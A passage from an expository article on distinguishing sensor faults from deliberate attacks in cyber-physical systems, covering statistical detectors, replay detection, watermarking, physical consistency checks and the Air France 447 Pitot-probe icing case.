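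The researchers used these data to choose the error bound ε and the number of faulty readings e for several window lengths. A wide bound leaves few faulty readings. As it shrinks, their number rises slowly, then quickly once ordinary noise starts to fall outside it. The researchers picked the values at the point where the rise speeds up. With a window of 50 readings, these were ε = 0.19 m/s and e = 9 for GPS, and ε = 0.195 m/s and e = 11 for the left encoder. This pair of sensors therefore needs 21 disagreements in 50 readings to raise an alarm, which takes at least 2.1 seconds if the sensors agreed beforehand.

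For the evaluation they recorded 17 further runs, averaging 50 seconds each, and added attacks to the recorded readings of one sensor at a time. The bias attack added 0.8 m/s to each reading, and the random attack added a random amount between 0 and 0.8 m/s. In the greedy attack, the attacker knew the other sensors' readings and chose a false value that left the true speed as uncertain as possible while avoiding detection. Once the window was full, they ran one test for each new reading. The table gives the percentage of these tests that raised an alarm.

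| Detector | No attack (false alarms) | Bias attack | Random attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.06 | 62.7 | 4.9 | 0 |
| w = 10 | 0.64 | 99.7 | 36.1 | 0.48 |
| w = 50 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 0 |
| w = 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Longer windows did better in every column except the one for the greedy attack, and they reached their final detection rates only slightly later. The 0.48% rate for the greedy attack is not evidence of detection, because the same detector raised alarms more often than that when there was no attack. The bias attack was fairly easy to detect, because the bias was 0.8 m/s on a vehicle that had trained at 1 m/s.

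The method raised no false alarms in 17 runs, which is encouraging, but the runs total only about 14 minutes. If they are treated as independent trials, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 16% of runs, at 95% confidence. It could be higher in a new environment. For example, if GPS readings went wrong for three seconds under a bridge, 30 readings would be faulty. The method allows only nine in 50, so it would report an attack.

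The more basic objection is that the method distinguishes brief errors from persistent ones, rather than accidents from deliberate attacks. Park and colleagues define a sensor as attacked if it ever breaks its transient fault model, and they acknowledge that this treats permanent faults and attacks alike. An encoder with a damaged wheel would count as attacked. Their guarantee that correct fault models produce no false alarms relies on the same definition. The experiment included no permanent faults, so its results could not show this limitation.

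The result can still help estimate the probability of an attack. Suppose attacks cause 2% of a vehicle's disagreements, transient faults cause 60% and permanent faults cause 38%. If an alarm rules out transient faults and is equally likely under the other two causes, the probability of an attack rises from 2% to 2/(2 + 38), or 5%. A permanent fault is still 19 times as likely as an attack.

#### What the 2017 version adds

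The journal version, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), reports the same LandShark detection and false-alarm rates. It adds a method that limits the damage from an attacker who stays within a sensor's allowance but is not designed to detect such an attacker.

The procedure first calculates the largest number of rounds in a window in which too many sensors could be wrong at once. It then takes the speed range from each recent round, updates it with a model of the vehicle, and keeps the values that fall within enough of the updated ranges. As long as every sensor stays within its fault model and the vehicle model is right, the resulting range must contain the true speed. With a window of 50 rounds, at most one sensor assumed wrong in a normal round, and speed disturbances of at most 0.001 m/s per step, the range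 averaged 0.40 m/s wide. With disturbances of up to 0.005 m/s, it averaged 0.54 m/s, which is wide for a vehicle that moves at about 1 m/s.

Park and colleagues also simulated 200 systems, each with 15 sensors, seven of them attacked. Some versions of the detector could now catch the greedy attack, probably because the attacker had to stay consistent with many more sensors. The simulated healthy sensors followed their fault models by design, so these runs do not test what happens when the models are wrong.

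### Small errors that persist

The transient fault model ignores any disagreement smaller than the combined error bounds, however long it lasts. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, catches small errors by adding them up. Murguia and Ruths apply it to z, the squared residual scaled by its normal variation, which averages the number of sensors, m, in normal operation. A running total S starts at zero, and each reading changes it:

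S_new = max(0, S_old + z − b)

When S exceeds a threshold τ, it triggers an alarm and resets to zero. The constant b must be larger than m, because otherwise S would climb even when nothing was wrong. The chi-squared test instead raises an alarm whenever a single z exceeds a threshold α, regardless of earlier values.

Suppose the tank's level sensor reports once a minute and its residual has a standard deviation of 5 mm. A small persistent bias then shifts the average residual from zero to 5 mm. For a fair comparison, each test should raise a false alarm on at most one in 10,000 readings, or about once a week. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the chi-squared test meets this limit with α = 15.1, and CUSUM meets it with b = 1.5 and τ = 32.

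| | Chi-squared test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for an alarm | One residual beyond 19.5 mm | S above 32 |
| Effect of the 5 mm bias | 0.19% chance of an alarm per reading | S rises by about 0.5 per reading |
| Average wait for an alarm | About 520 readings (nearly 9 hours) | About 64 readings (about an hour) |

The bias raises the average of z from 1 to 2, and CUSUM subtracts 1.5, which leaves the rise of 0.5. The advantage disappears for large errors. The 60 mm residual in the earlier example gives z = 144, which sets off both tests at once.

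CUSUM also restricts attackers who know how the detector works. Murguia and Ruths consider an attacker who can see and change every reading, and who keeps the residual just small enough to avoid an alarm. This attacker can hold z at α indefinitely under the chi-squared test, but only at b under CUSUM, after one larger push that uses up the threshold. At the tank, the lasting residual would be 19.5 mm under the chi-squared test and about 6 mm under CUSUM. To evade CUSUM, the attacker would also need to know the current value of S, which the detector does not send over the network.

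The difference depends on the settings. In a simulated chemical reactor with three measured outputs and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the bound on long-run error was only 1.28 times as large under the chi-squared test as under CUSUM. These bounds apply only to processes that settle down by themselves. In an unstable process, the error in the estimated state can grow without limit under either test.

Like the transient fault model, CUSUM is weak at attribution, because a 5 mm bias raises S at the same rate whether an attacker or a bent bracket causes it. However, the last reading at which S was zero gives a rough estimate of when the error began, which operators can compare with maintenance logs or their list of sensitive events.

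### Residuals that are not random

Because z is a square, both tests ignore the sign of a single sensor's residual, and neither looks for patterns in the order of the readings. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo use both the sign and the order in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020). If the model is good and nobody is interfering, residuals should fall evenly on both sides of zero and in no particular order. An attacker who steers a vehicle with small false readings may disturb one of these properties even when every residual is of normal size.

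The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the residuals are balanced around zero. It ranks the residuals in a window by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. Residuals of +4, −1, +3 and +2 mm have ranks 4, 1, 3 and 2, so the positive sum is 9 and the negative sum is 1. Four residuals are too few for a conclusion. For a window of ℓ residuals, each sum should average ℓ(ℓ + 1)/4, with a variance of ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/24. With 100 residuals, the average is 2,525 and the standard deviation is 291. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm if either sum is more than about 570 from the average.

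The runs test checks the order of the residuals by counting unbroken runs of rises or falls from one residual to the next. A random series of n residuals should have (2n − 1)/3 runs on average, with a variance of (16n − 29)/90. For 100 residuals, that is about 66 runs with a standard deviation of 4.2. Bonczek and colleagues use the number of differences, 99, in the formula instead of the number of residuals, but this lowers the expected count by less than one run.

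They simulated two attacks on a ground vehicle's speed sensor, using windows of 100 readings. The one-sided attack moved the average residual away from zero and reduced its spread. The patterned attack made the residual repeatedly rise three times and then fall once, which produces about 50 runs in 100 readings, almost four standard deviations below the expected number. With every test set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the percentages of readings with an alarm were as follows.

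| | No attack | One-sided attack | Patterned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon test | 3.9 | 99.8 | 3.8 |
| Runs test | 4.9 | 5.1 | 100 |
| One-reading threshold | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| CUSUM | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Bonczek and colleagues chose both attacks to avoid setting off the two tests in the bottom rows, so the comparison is somewhat one-sided. In another simulation, an attack that satisfied both randomness tests set off CUSUM, so the tests seem to complement each other. In a physical experiment, the researchers falsified the heading of a small vehicle driving between four points around a forbidden area. Both attacks steered it into the area without raising the alarm rate of the one-reading threshold, but the matching randomness test responded each time.

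A fully informed attacker can still get past the Wilcoxon test. The best strategy is to push some residuals to the detector's limit on one side and keep the rest tiny and on the other side. If a share β of the residuals is at the limit, they take the highest ranks, and for a long window the two rank sums balance when (1 − β)² = 1/2, or β ≈ 0.29. The attacker can therefore push the residual to the limit in at most about 29% of readings, but could do so in all of them without the randomness test.

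Innocent causes can also produce non-random residuals. An ordinary bias puts them mostly on one side of zero, as the one-sided attack does. Waves on the surface of a tank make successive residuals rise and fall together, which leaves too few runs. A float valve that lets a tank fill slowly and empty quickly would produce the same sawtooth as the patterned attack if the model ignored the valve. A randomness alarm is therefore evidence that either the readings or the model is wrong. It is evidence of an attack only to the extent that the same test raised no alarm under similar conditions in the past.

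### Repeated noise as a sign of replay

Replay attacks leave a more distinctive trace. Bonczek and colleagues point out that when the noise is random and continuous, two consecutive residuals have zero probability of being exactly equal. They do not discuss replay, but the same reasoning applies to whole stretches of readings. A recording contains the noise from the day the attacker made it, so after a replay the same noise appears twice in the plant's log.

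Sensors round their readings, so some matches occur by chance. If a level sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm and reports whole millimetres, two readings taken at the same true level agree about 5.6% of the time. The probability of twenty matches in a row is then about 1 in 10²⁵, if the noise is independent from one reading to the next. Even among all pairs of 20-reading stretches in a year of one-minute readings, such a match would almost never occur by chance.

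An attacker can prevent an exact match by adding fresh noise to the recording. If the added noise is as strong as the original, the total noise becomes 41% larger, which is detectable. The combined noise would also still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the original noise. Over 100 readings, unrelated noise rarely produces a correlation above 0.2 at any one offset, or above about 0.5 anywhere in a year's log. The comparison has to use only the noise left after subtracting the real changes in water level, because a tank that fills and empties every day will have similar levels at the same hour each day.

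The search fails if the log does not go back far enough to include the readings the attacker recorded, or if the attacker generates new noise instead of replaying recorded noise. It can also produce false alarms. A stuck sensor repeats one value, and a very quiet sensor on a still tank can repeat itself for hours, so the search should skip stretches with little variation. A gateway that stores readings during a network outage may send some of them twice. These duplicates usually keep their original timestamps, while an attacker has to present old readings as new. A software error that stamps stored readings with the time they were sent would remove that difference.

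## What does the pattern across several sensors show?

Operators can also ask which sensors are wrong and what those sensors have in common. Four patterns favour different causes.

| Sensors with false readings | Cause favoured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | Fault | Weak, because an attacker may need only one sensor |
| Sensors that share weather or power | Environment or common-cause failure | Strong if records confirm a storm or a power failure |
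| Sensors that share a network path | Attack, or a fault in the shared equipment | Strong against separate sensor faults, weaker against a faulty gateway |
| Sensors whose readings still fit the laws of physics | Attack, if other evidence shows that the readings are false | Strong, because accidental errors rarely match. Without such evidence, a real change is more likely |

The SWaT attack that Goh and colleagues staged needed only one level sensor, so a single bad sensor doesn't rule out an attack. If 90% of faults and 40% of attacks affect a single sensor, finding only one bad sensor favours a fault by 2.25 to 1, which barely changes most prior estimates of the probability of an attack.

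Abnormal readings that come only from sensors on one network path can be much stronger evidence of an attack, as the gateway clue was in the earlier worked example, unless gateways often fail.

These groups often overlap, because sensors in one cabinet may share a power supply, a gateway and exposure to the same roof leak. The most useful sensors for separating these causes are those in one group but not another. If a battery-powered sensor on the same gateway is also wrong, the power supply is probably not the cause. If a sensor with the same power supply but a different gateway is still correct, the gateway becomes the most likely cause. Neither observation shows whether the gateway is broken or compromised.

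### Why coincidence is informative

If 15 sensors each fail once a year on average, at random and independently, two particular sensors will begin to fail in the same ten-minute interval about once in 52,560 years, because a year has 52,560 such intervals. Fifteen sensors form 105 pairs, so at least two of them will begin to fail in the same interval about once in 500 years. At least three will do so about once in six million years.

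Because independent faults so rarely coincide, even a rare attack is a good explanation when several sensors go wrong at once. If an attacker falsifies several of these sensors at once every 100 years, attacks cause five times as many coincidences as independent faults do, so the probability that a given coincidence is an attack is 83%.

That figure falls sharply if the sensors share a cause of failure, because a coincidence is strong evidence against separate accidents but not against a single accident that affects several sensors. Suppose several of them share a power supply that fails once in ten years. Power failures then produce 50 times as many coincidences as independent faults do, and the attack probability drops to 9%. If storms also disturb several sensors twice a year, it drops to about 0.5%.

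The calculation becomes inaccurate if sensors share even a small fraction of their failures. If 1% of each sensor's failures affected one other sensor, double failures would occur about once in 13 years, nearly 40 times as often as if failures were independent. The shared cause may be hard to find on a wiring diagram. It could be a batch of identical parts, a technician who made the same calibration mistake at every site, or a satellite navigation signal that several receivers depend on.

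The calculation applies only to failures that begin together. If each fault goes unrepaired for a month, there is a 36% chance at any moment that at least two of the 15 sensors are wrong. Operators who find two bad sensors during an inspection therefore learn little until they know when each one went wrong.

### Comparing a sensor with its neighbours

Independence is also the basis of a method for telling faults from real events. Krishnamachari and Iyengar (2003), in *Distributed Bayesian Algorithms for Fault-Tolerant Event Region Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, consider a field of sensors that each report a high or low concentration of a chemical. A real cloud of the chemical should affect neighbouring sensors together, whereas faults should be scattered. If a sensor has N neighbours, k of them agree with it, and each sensor is wrong with probability p, their estimate that its reading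 is right is:

(1 − p)k / [(1 − p)k + p(N − k)]

With p = 0.1 and one of four neighbours in agreement, the formula gives a 75% probability that the sensor's reading is correct. That is far too high if all five sensors are measuring the same conditions, because two readings then support the sensor's value and three contradict it. With even prior odds and independent faults, Bayes' rule gives only 10%. The results differ because the formula treats the share of neighbours that agree as a probability.

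The best decision rule that Krishnamachari and Iyengar derive does not require the percentage. It keeps a reading if at least half the neighbouring sensors agree with it and reverses it otherwise. In their theoretical analysis and simulations, the rule corrected 85–95% of faults when up to 10% of the sensors were faulty.

The method has no category for an attack. If three of an accurate sensor's four neighbours gave false readings, the method would "correct" the accurate sensor, whether an attack or an accident had caused the false readings.

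### Air France Flight 447

Such an accident happened to the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. BEA, the French air-accident investigation authority, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots lost control of the flight path, and the aircraft stalled.

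The A330 had three separate speed systems, each with its own probe and its own computer controlling the probe's heating. Yet all three speed readings dropped within about four seconds. If each system failed independently once a year, all three would begin to fail in the same four-second interval about once in 60 trillion years. An analyst who assumed independence would have had good reason to suspect sabotage.

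But all three probes were in the same air. BEA explains that ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, leaving no visible ice there, but can enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater and drain holes can remove them, they build up and block the pressure measurement. The blockage usually clears after a minute or two. Separate heaters do not help much in weather that overwhelms all of them.

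Voting among the three systems has a similar weakness. The flight-control computers normally use the median speed. When one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. This works if one probe is blocked, but two blocked probes that agree can outvote a good one. In two of the 13 similar events that BEA studied on A330 and A340 aircraft, the autopilot was back in use while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. Weather caused this false agreement, but a coordinated attacker would try to create the same pattern.

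#### Evidence from other readings

The aircraft's other readings can help identify a blocked probe. The computers use the measured pressure to correct the altitude and calculate the temperature and wind, so a blockage distorts those values too. In BEA's example, an A330 is flying at Mach 0.8 (80% of the speed of sound) when icing reduces the measured value to Mach 0.3.

| | Real value | Indicated value |
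|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | About 34,700 feet |
| Air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The implied wind is the most obvious contradiction. The inertial units, which do not use the probes, still show a ground speed of 431 knots. If the true airspeed were only 182 knots, the aircraft would need a 249-knot tailwind, and a 30-knot headwind does not change into that in a few seconds.

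The change in altitude is better evidence about the cause. Someone who altered only the final speed values would leave the altitude unchanged. In the conditions of Flight 447, a blocked probe would lower the indicated altitude by 300 to 350 feet in two of the systems but by only 80 feet in the third, because each system corrects for the position of its own pressure sensors. To imitate ice, an attacker would have to reproduce that difference or falsify the pressure before the computers used it.

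The false wind, altitude and calculated temperature all follow from one false pressure, so they should not count as three independent pieces of evidence for icing. In some of the 13 events, BEA found that the recorded temperature started to rise before the speed anomalies appeared. This is a separate clue, because the false speed could not have caused the earlier rise. All 13 events occurred in turbulence and unstable air with powerful convection, which would justify a high prior probability that weather was the cause the next time the speeds failed together under those conditions.

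### Checking readings against physics

The wind calculation is a physical consistency check, which tests whether several readings could all be true at once. Another example is a small flow network in which four wells each produce 20 units of flow and feed a shared pipe whose meter reads 80. The flow through each well's valve equals ten times the square root of the pressure drop across it, measured in bar, so a flow of 20 needs a drop of 4 bar.

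Now suppose the real flows and pressures stay the same while one or two flow readings become false.

| | Well A | Well B | Well C | Well D | Sum of wells | Pipe | Relations that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | None |
| One false reading | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 80 | Total flow; pressure at A |
| Two offsetting readings | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | Pressure at A and B |

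With one false reading, the total is enough to detect the problem but not to locate it. Any of the five flow meters might be wrong, or 10 units might be leaking out before the pipe meter. A flow of 30 at well A would need a pressure drop of 9 bar, but the pressure sensors show 4 bar, so the flow meter at A is probably wrong. If the pressure drop matched the flow at all four wells, a faulty pipe meter or a leak would be more likely.

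When two false readings offset each other, the total looks correct. The pressure relations still fail at two wells, because the false flow of 30 would need a pressure drop of 9 bar and the false flow of 10 would need a drop of 1 bar.

Offsetting errors are considerably stronger evidence of an attack than a single error, because two independent faults would have to occur together and also cancel. If a faulty meter's error is equally likely to be anything from −20 to +20 units, a second error will cancel an error of +10 to within one unit only 5% of the time. However, accidentally swapped cables can also produce offsetting errors and are worth checking for. If the wells produced 30 and 10 and a technician swapped their cables, each reading would appear at the wrong well. The total would be right, but both pressure relations would fail.

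An attacker can make the false readings satisfy the pressure relations by falsifying more sensors. Suppose the shared pipe is at 10 bar and the pressure upstream of each valve is 14 bar. Changing the upstream readings to 19 bar at well A and 11 bar at well B would make the apparent pressure drops 9 and 1 bar. All the relations would then hold, but the attacker would have to falsify four sensors instead of two. The readings would match a state the process could really be in, with well A producing more and well B less, so no check based on these relations could expose them.

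Adding relations therefore raises the number of sensors that an attacker must control, provided that the new sensors are not on the same compromised network. Noise can also hide small errors. If each flow meter has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the difference between the summed flows and the pipe reading has a standard deviation of about 1.1 units. A false change of 2 units at one well is less than twice that and could easily go unnoticed.

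### Small disturbances shared by many sensors

A disturbance too small to detect in one sensor may be detectable in the average of many. Suppose 50 sensors share a disturbance half as large as the independent noise in each one. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of seven but leaves the disturbance unchanged, making it 3.5 times as large as the remaining noise. However, it is difficult to know which 50 sensors to average.

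Lokhov, Lemons and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of Cyber-Physical Faults and Intrusions from Physical Correlations*, find the group from the correlations between signals. Their method has four steps:

1. Subtract from each signal its running mean, for instance over 30 minutes, to remove slow trends.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of detrended signals over a longer window, such as 200 minutes.
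3. Arrange the correlations in a matrix, with zeros in place of each signal's correlation with itself, and calculate its eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the main patterns in the matrix.
4. Raise an alarm if the largest eigenvalue stands clearly apart from the rest.

The test in the last step is Δ₁ > Δ₂ + δ. Here Δ₁ is the gap between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues, Δ₂ is the next gap, and δ measures the typical size of the gaps. If every pair in a group of k sensors has a correlation of c, and the group has no correlation with the other sensors, the largest eigenvalue is (k − 1)c. In the example with 50 sensors, a correlation of only 0.2 gives an eigenvalue of 9.8. Its eigenvector gives each sensor a weight, and the sensors with the largest weights are the likely members of the group.

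Lokhov and colleagues tested the method on 974 signals from the air-conditioning system of an office building at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Conflicting control loops made one fan oscillate mildly at certain times of day, too weakly for the researchers to identify the problem from individual room signals. The method raised an alarm during the oscillations, but not when the researchers removed the signals connected to that fan, when the fan was not oscillating, or when its output varied smoothly over about half a day.

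The method also located the source with some success. With a 30-minute running mean and a 120-minute correlation window, the 30 signals it ranked highest were all among the 209 served by the fan. When the researchers had it pick 209 signals, more than half were wrong. With a ten-minute running mean, the method raised no alarm, and most of its top 30 signals were wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers imitated a small intrusion. They raised the temperature settings of ten air inlets by 0.5 °F for half an hour, then lowered them by 1 °F for another half hour. Of the 30 signals from those inlets, 16 became noticeably correlated. The researchers then hid these 16 among varying numbers of other signals. The method became less reliable at finding all 16 when the total reached about 256, the square of 16, but it still found at least half whenever it raised an alarm. This fits the theoretical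 limit that a group hidden among N signals must contain roughly √N of them to be found reliably. Among 974 signals that is about 31, so an attacker who falsifies three or four sensors is well below the limit.

A larger gap for attribution is that neither experiment included falsified sensor readings. The fan really oscillated and the temperature settings really changed. Lokhov and colleagues use the fan as a stand-in for an attack, and their method does not separate faults from attacks. It gives a list of affected sensors to operators, who can then check whether those sensors share a power supply, weather or a network path. The method also assumes that detrended signals are essentially unrelated in normal operation. Passing clouds that repeatedly shaded one side of the building could break that assumption without any fault or attack.

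### Separating errors from attacks with hidden Markov models

*An Approach for Detecting and Distinguishing Errors versus Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Basile, Gupta and colleagues, 2006) uses hidden Markov models, which describe a process that moves between unobservable states, each producing observations with certain probabilities. One model represents how the environment behaves without errors or attacks, and another represents how the corrupted data behave. The method uses the structure of these models to determine what type of error or attack is present.

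Warriach, Aiello and Tei (2012) describe a closely similar procedure for faults in *A Machine Learning Approach for Identifying and Classifying Faults*. They sort the readings from each time window into states, such as 10, 20 and 30 °C. They treat the state with the most readings as the true one and the state nearest to the average of all the readings as the visible one. One model links true states to visible states, and a second links true states to the states of faulty sensors.

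Suppose ten sensors are in a place where the temperature is 10 °C. If one sensor is stuck at 30 °C, the average is 12 °C and the visible state is still 10 °C. The error shows up only in the model of the faulty sensor, which gives the same value whatever the true state is. If an attacker instead changes four sensors to 30 °C, the average is 18 °C and the visible state becomes 20 °C, so the attack changes the network's overall picture of the environment. The true state is still taken to be 10 °C because the six unaltered sensors form the largest group.

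Such changes affect the table of probabilities that links true states (the rows) to visible states (the columns). Warriach and colleagues check whether its rows and columns are orthogonal, which here means that no two rows have nonzero entries in the same column and no two columns have nonzero entries in the same row. An attacker who hides a real rise from 10 to 20 °C makes two true states look the same, so two rows overlap. An attacker who sometimes invents such a rise makes one true state look like two, so two columns overlap.

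The distinction can fail in both directions. Warriach and colleagues found that temperature sensors with low batteries stuck at 122 °C. With one such sensor and nine that read 10 °C, the average rises to 21 °C and the visible state changes to 20 °C, just as it did with the four falsified sensors. A flat battery could therefore look like an attack unless the method recognises the constant value as a fault. And if the attacker changes six of the ten sensors in the same way, the false readings form the largest group and the method treats them as correct.

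Basile and colleagues demonstrated their technique on a month of real readings from small wireless sensors on Great Duck Island. The paper's abstract mentions no real attack on that network, so any attacks in the demonstration were presumably simulated. It also gives no figure for how often the technique mistook errors for attacks or attacks for errors. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence that the technique can run on real sensor data than that it tells errors from attacks accurately. Warriach and colleagues tested faults but no attacks, so their results don't show how accurately the two can be told apart.

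## What can active tests and network records add?

*A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) describes an attacker who tampers with a plant's controls, calculates how much this should change each reading, and subtracts that amount. If the attacker's model of the plant is exact, the readings have the same statistics as in normal operation, so no test that examines only the readings can detect the attack. Replay attacks, which substitute recorded readings for current ones, are easier to detect because the repeated noise can expose them, but an attacker can disguise the noise.

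An active test makes a change in the plant that the attacker cannot predict, then checks whether the readings respond. Network and computer records can show where a reading changed along its route.

### A secret signal in the control input

A watermark is a secret signal added to a control input or a sensor reading so that it can be checked for later. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding one to the control input to detect replay attacks.

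The tank from the earlier examples can illustrate the method. Suppose its inflow and outflow balance, and its level sensor reports once a minute with a noise of 5 mm. The test has three steps:

1. Each minute, the controller secretly picks plus or minus at random and adds 6 litres to that minute's inflow or takes 6 litres away.
2. It predicts the trace in the readings. The tank's floor is 1.5 square metres, so 6 litres should move the level by 4 mm, which is too little to stand out from the noise in any one reading.
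3. It takes the change in the reading over each minute, reverses the sign if it had picked minus, and averages the results.

The average is near 4 mm for a live sensor and near zero for a recording, because the recording's rises and falls are unrelated to the controller's current choices. After 100 minutes, noise shifts the average by only about 0.7 mm for a live sensor and 0.8 mm for a recording that contains an old watermark. If the controller requires an average of at least 2 mm, a live sensor fails about 0.2% of the time and a recording passes about 0.7% of the time.

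A constant bias cancels out of the changes in a sensor's readings, so the sensor passes the test. A failed test is therefore more than 400 times as probable under a replay attack as under a constant bias. The test is less helpful for other causes.

| Cause | Average after 100 minutes |
|---|---|
| Healthy sensor | About 4 mm |
| Constant bias | About 4 mm |
| Constant offset that an attacker adds to live readings | About 4 mm |
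| Gain error of 10% | About 4.4 mm |
| Replay attack | About 0 |
| Stuck value | 0 |

The test shows whether the readings respond to the plant, but not whether someone has interfered with them. A stuck value fails the test just as a replay attack does. The stuck value can usually be recognized by its lack of noise, but a sensor behind a blocked tube might still produce electrical noise. An attacker who adds an offset to live readings leaves the watermark in place, and Griffioen and colleagues warn that watermarking can fail against such attacks when the attacker knows the model.

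The watermark also disturbs the process. In the example, the random additions would typically move the level by about 40 mm in 100 minutes if the controller did not correct for them. Halving the signal to 3 litres reduces the disturbance, but the test then needs four times as many readings, which takes nearly seven hours. According to POWER magazine's *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers have tested a version called dynamic watermarking on several systems.

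### Separating a replay attack from a bias

*Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to tell a replay attack from a sensor bias after an alarm. The replay attack affects all the sensors and lasts as long as the recording, while the fault adds a constant bias to one or more sensors. The method assumes that exactly one of these has happened and that a separate detector has already raised the alarm. That detector may use ordinary watermarks, which the system switches off after the alarm.

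The two threats produce errors that develop differently. During a replay attack, the controller receives the same readings as it did during the recording, so it sends the same commands. The plant as it is now and the plant as it was during the recording therefore get identical inputs and differ only in their starting states. The plant's own dynamics determine how that difference develops:

Replay attack: error(t) = C e^(A(t − T_d)) θ_a

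Bias: error(t) = θ_f

The matrix A describes how the plant's state changes by itself, C describes what the sensors measure, and T_d is the time of the alarm. The two unknowns are θ_a, the difference between the recorded and real states at that time, and θ_f, the constant bias.

The detector fits two explanations to the readings, a replay attack and a bias. From each fit, it calculates how the readings should have changed. Zhang and colleagues call this calculated signal a watermark, although nobody adds it to the plant. The detector subtracts each watermark from the estimated change and compares the remainder with a limit. If the remainder for one explanation exceeds its limit, the detector concludes that the other is correct. If neither remainder exceeds its limit, it makes no decision.

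The discrimination condition specifies which threats the method is certain to identify. For at least one sensor s, at some time t after the alarm, it requires:

|C_s g(t, d)| ≥ ρ̄_s(t) + E_s(t)

Here d is the part of the real threat's effect that the wrong explanation cannot reproduce. The function g passes d through the detector's filter, and C_s picks out the effect on sensor s. On the right, ρ̄_s is the largest remainder possible if the wrong explanation were true, and E_s accounts for the detector's uncertainty about the plant's exact state at the alarm. The two threats must therefore differ by more than the detector's uncertainty.

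The condition can fail in a water tank, for example. Suppose the recording starts at 800 mm when the real level is 700 mm, and the flows do not depend on the level. The controller repeats its old commands, so the real and recorded levels rise and fall together, 100 mm apart. The detector cannot distinguish this replay attack from a constant bias of +100 mm. A fresh watermark in the control input would separate them, because the real level would respond to it and the recording would not.

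Zhang and colleagues tested the method on one simulated replay attack and one simulated fault, in a plant with three state variables and two sensors. The attacker recorded 49.5 seconds of readings and began to replay them at 50 seconds. In the fault run, the two sensors acquired biases of 12 and 13 units at 49 seconds. The alarm came at 50.2 seconds in both runs, and the method identified the cause correctly each time. The simulation had no noise or disturbances, which the researchers left to future work, so it is better evidence that the algebra works than that the method would work in a real plant. The method also has no category for attacks other than replay. If an attacker added a constant offset to the readings, the method would call it a fault, because the offset has the same form as a bias.

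*Discrimination between Replay Attacks and Sensor Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, presents the group's second design from that year, which suits sensors that save bandwidth by transmitting only when a reading has changed enough. A biased reading alters the controller's commands, which feeds the error back into the plant, whereas a replay attack repeats the old commands exactly. The detector reconstructs the error and runs a model of the replay attack backwards in time. A result above a limit rules out a replay attack and so indicates a bias. But a small bias may stay below the limit, so a low result does not prove an attack.

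### A watermark on the sensor readings

Watermarking the sensor readings avoids disturbing the plant. Ferrari and Teixeira describe one way to do this in *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*. Filters beside the sensors alter the readings before they enter the network, and a remover at the other end restores them. The filters switch between secret settings, so a recording of old readings no longer matches the current settings. In normal operation, the controller performs as well as it would without the watermark.

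*A Sensor Watermarking Design for Threat Discrimination* (Zhang, Kasis and colleagues, 2022) adapts this idea to separate replay attacks from faults in sensors, actuators or the process itself. A generator adds a number to each reading, and a remover subtracts the same number. Both start at zero and increase their number by a fixed step Δ whenever they switch. The generator switches at random times and whenever the reading has changed by an amount η since the last switch. The remover switches whenever the signal it receives has changed by η. Because Δ is large, every switch by the generator causes a jump that makes the remover switch too. They stay synchronised even if a sensor is faulty, because both receive the faulty reading.

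A replay attack breaks the synchronisation because the recording carries an old watermark. In the simulation, Δ was 60 for each sensor. When the attacker started recording at 19 seconds, the generator had switched five times and was adding 300. When the replay began at 25 seconds, the remover was subtracting 420. The sudden drop in the signal made the remover switch again, to 480, so it subtracted 180 too much. The error persisted because later jumps in the recording raised the old watermark and the amount the remover subtracted equally.

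The detector compares its residual with two thresholds. The lower one is the largest residual that normal disturbances could cause, and the higher one is the largest that an allowed fault could cause. A residual above only the lower threshold indicates a fault, and one above both indicates a replay attack. In the simulation, the thresholds were about 21 and 44 by the time of the attack. The residual exceeded both during the replay attack, but only the lower one during a simulated fault.

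A loss of synchronisation shows that the remover did not receive the generator's current signal in the expected order. That points to a replay attack only if the equipment is reliable, because the two numbers could also stop matching if the generator restarted at zero after a power failure or a long network delay hid one of its switches. The higher threshold depends on an assumed maximum fault size, which was 10 in the simulation, so a sudden bias of 100 would count as an attack even if a fault caused it. The error of 180 also reaches the controller, so the controller needs a safe fallback as soon as synchronisation fails.

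This design can react to some offsets added to live readings, unlike a watermark in the control input. Under its rules, a sudden offset of at least η added on the network would trigger the remover but not the generator. An offset that grew slowly enough between switches would trigger neither, and an offset introduced before the generator would affect both alike. *Threat Discrimination Between Attacks and Faults for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear plants and a wider range of network attacks, with switching times that depend on secret seeds and random elements. Its evidence also comes from numerical simulations.

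### Changing how the plant behaves

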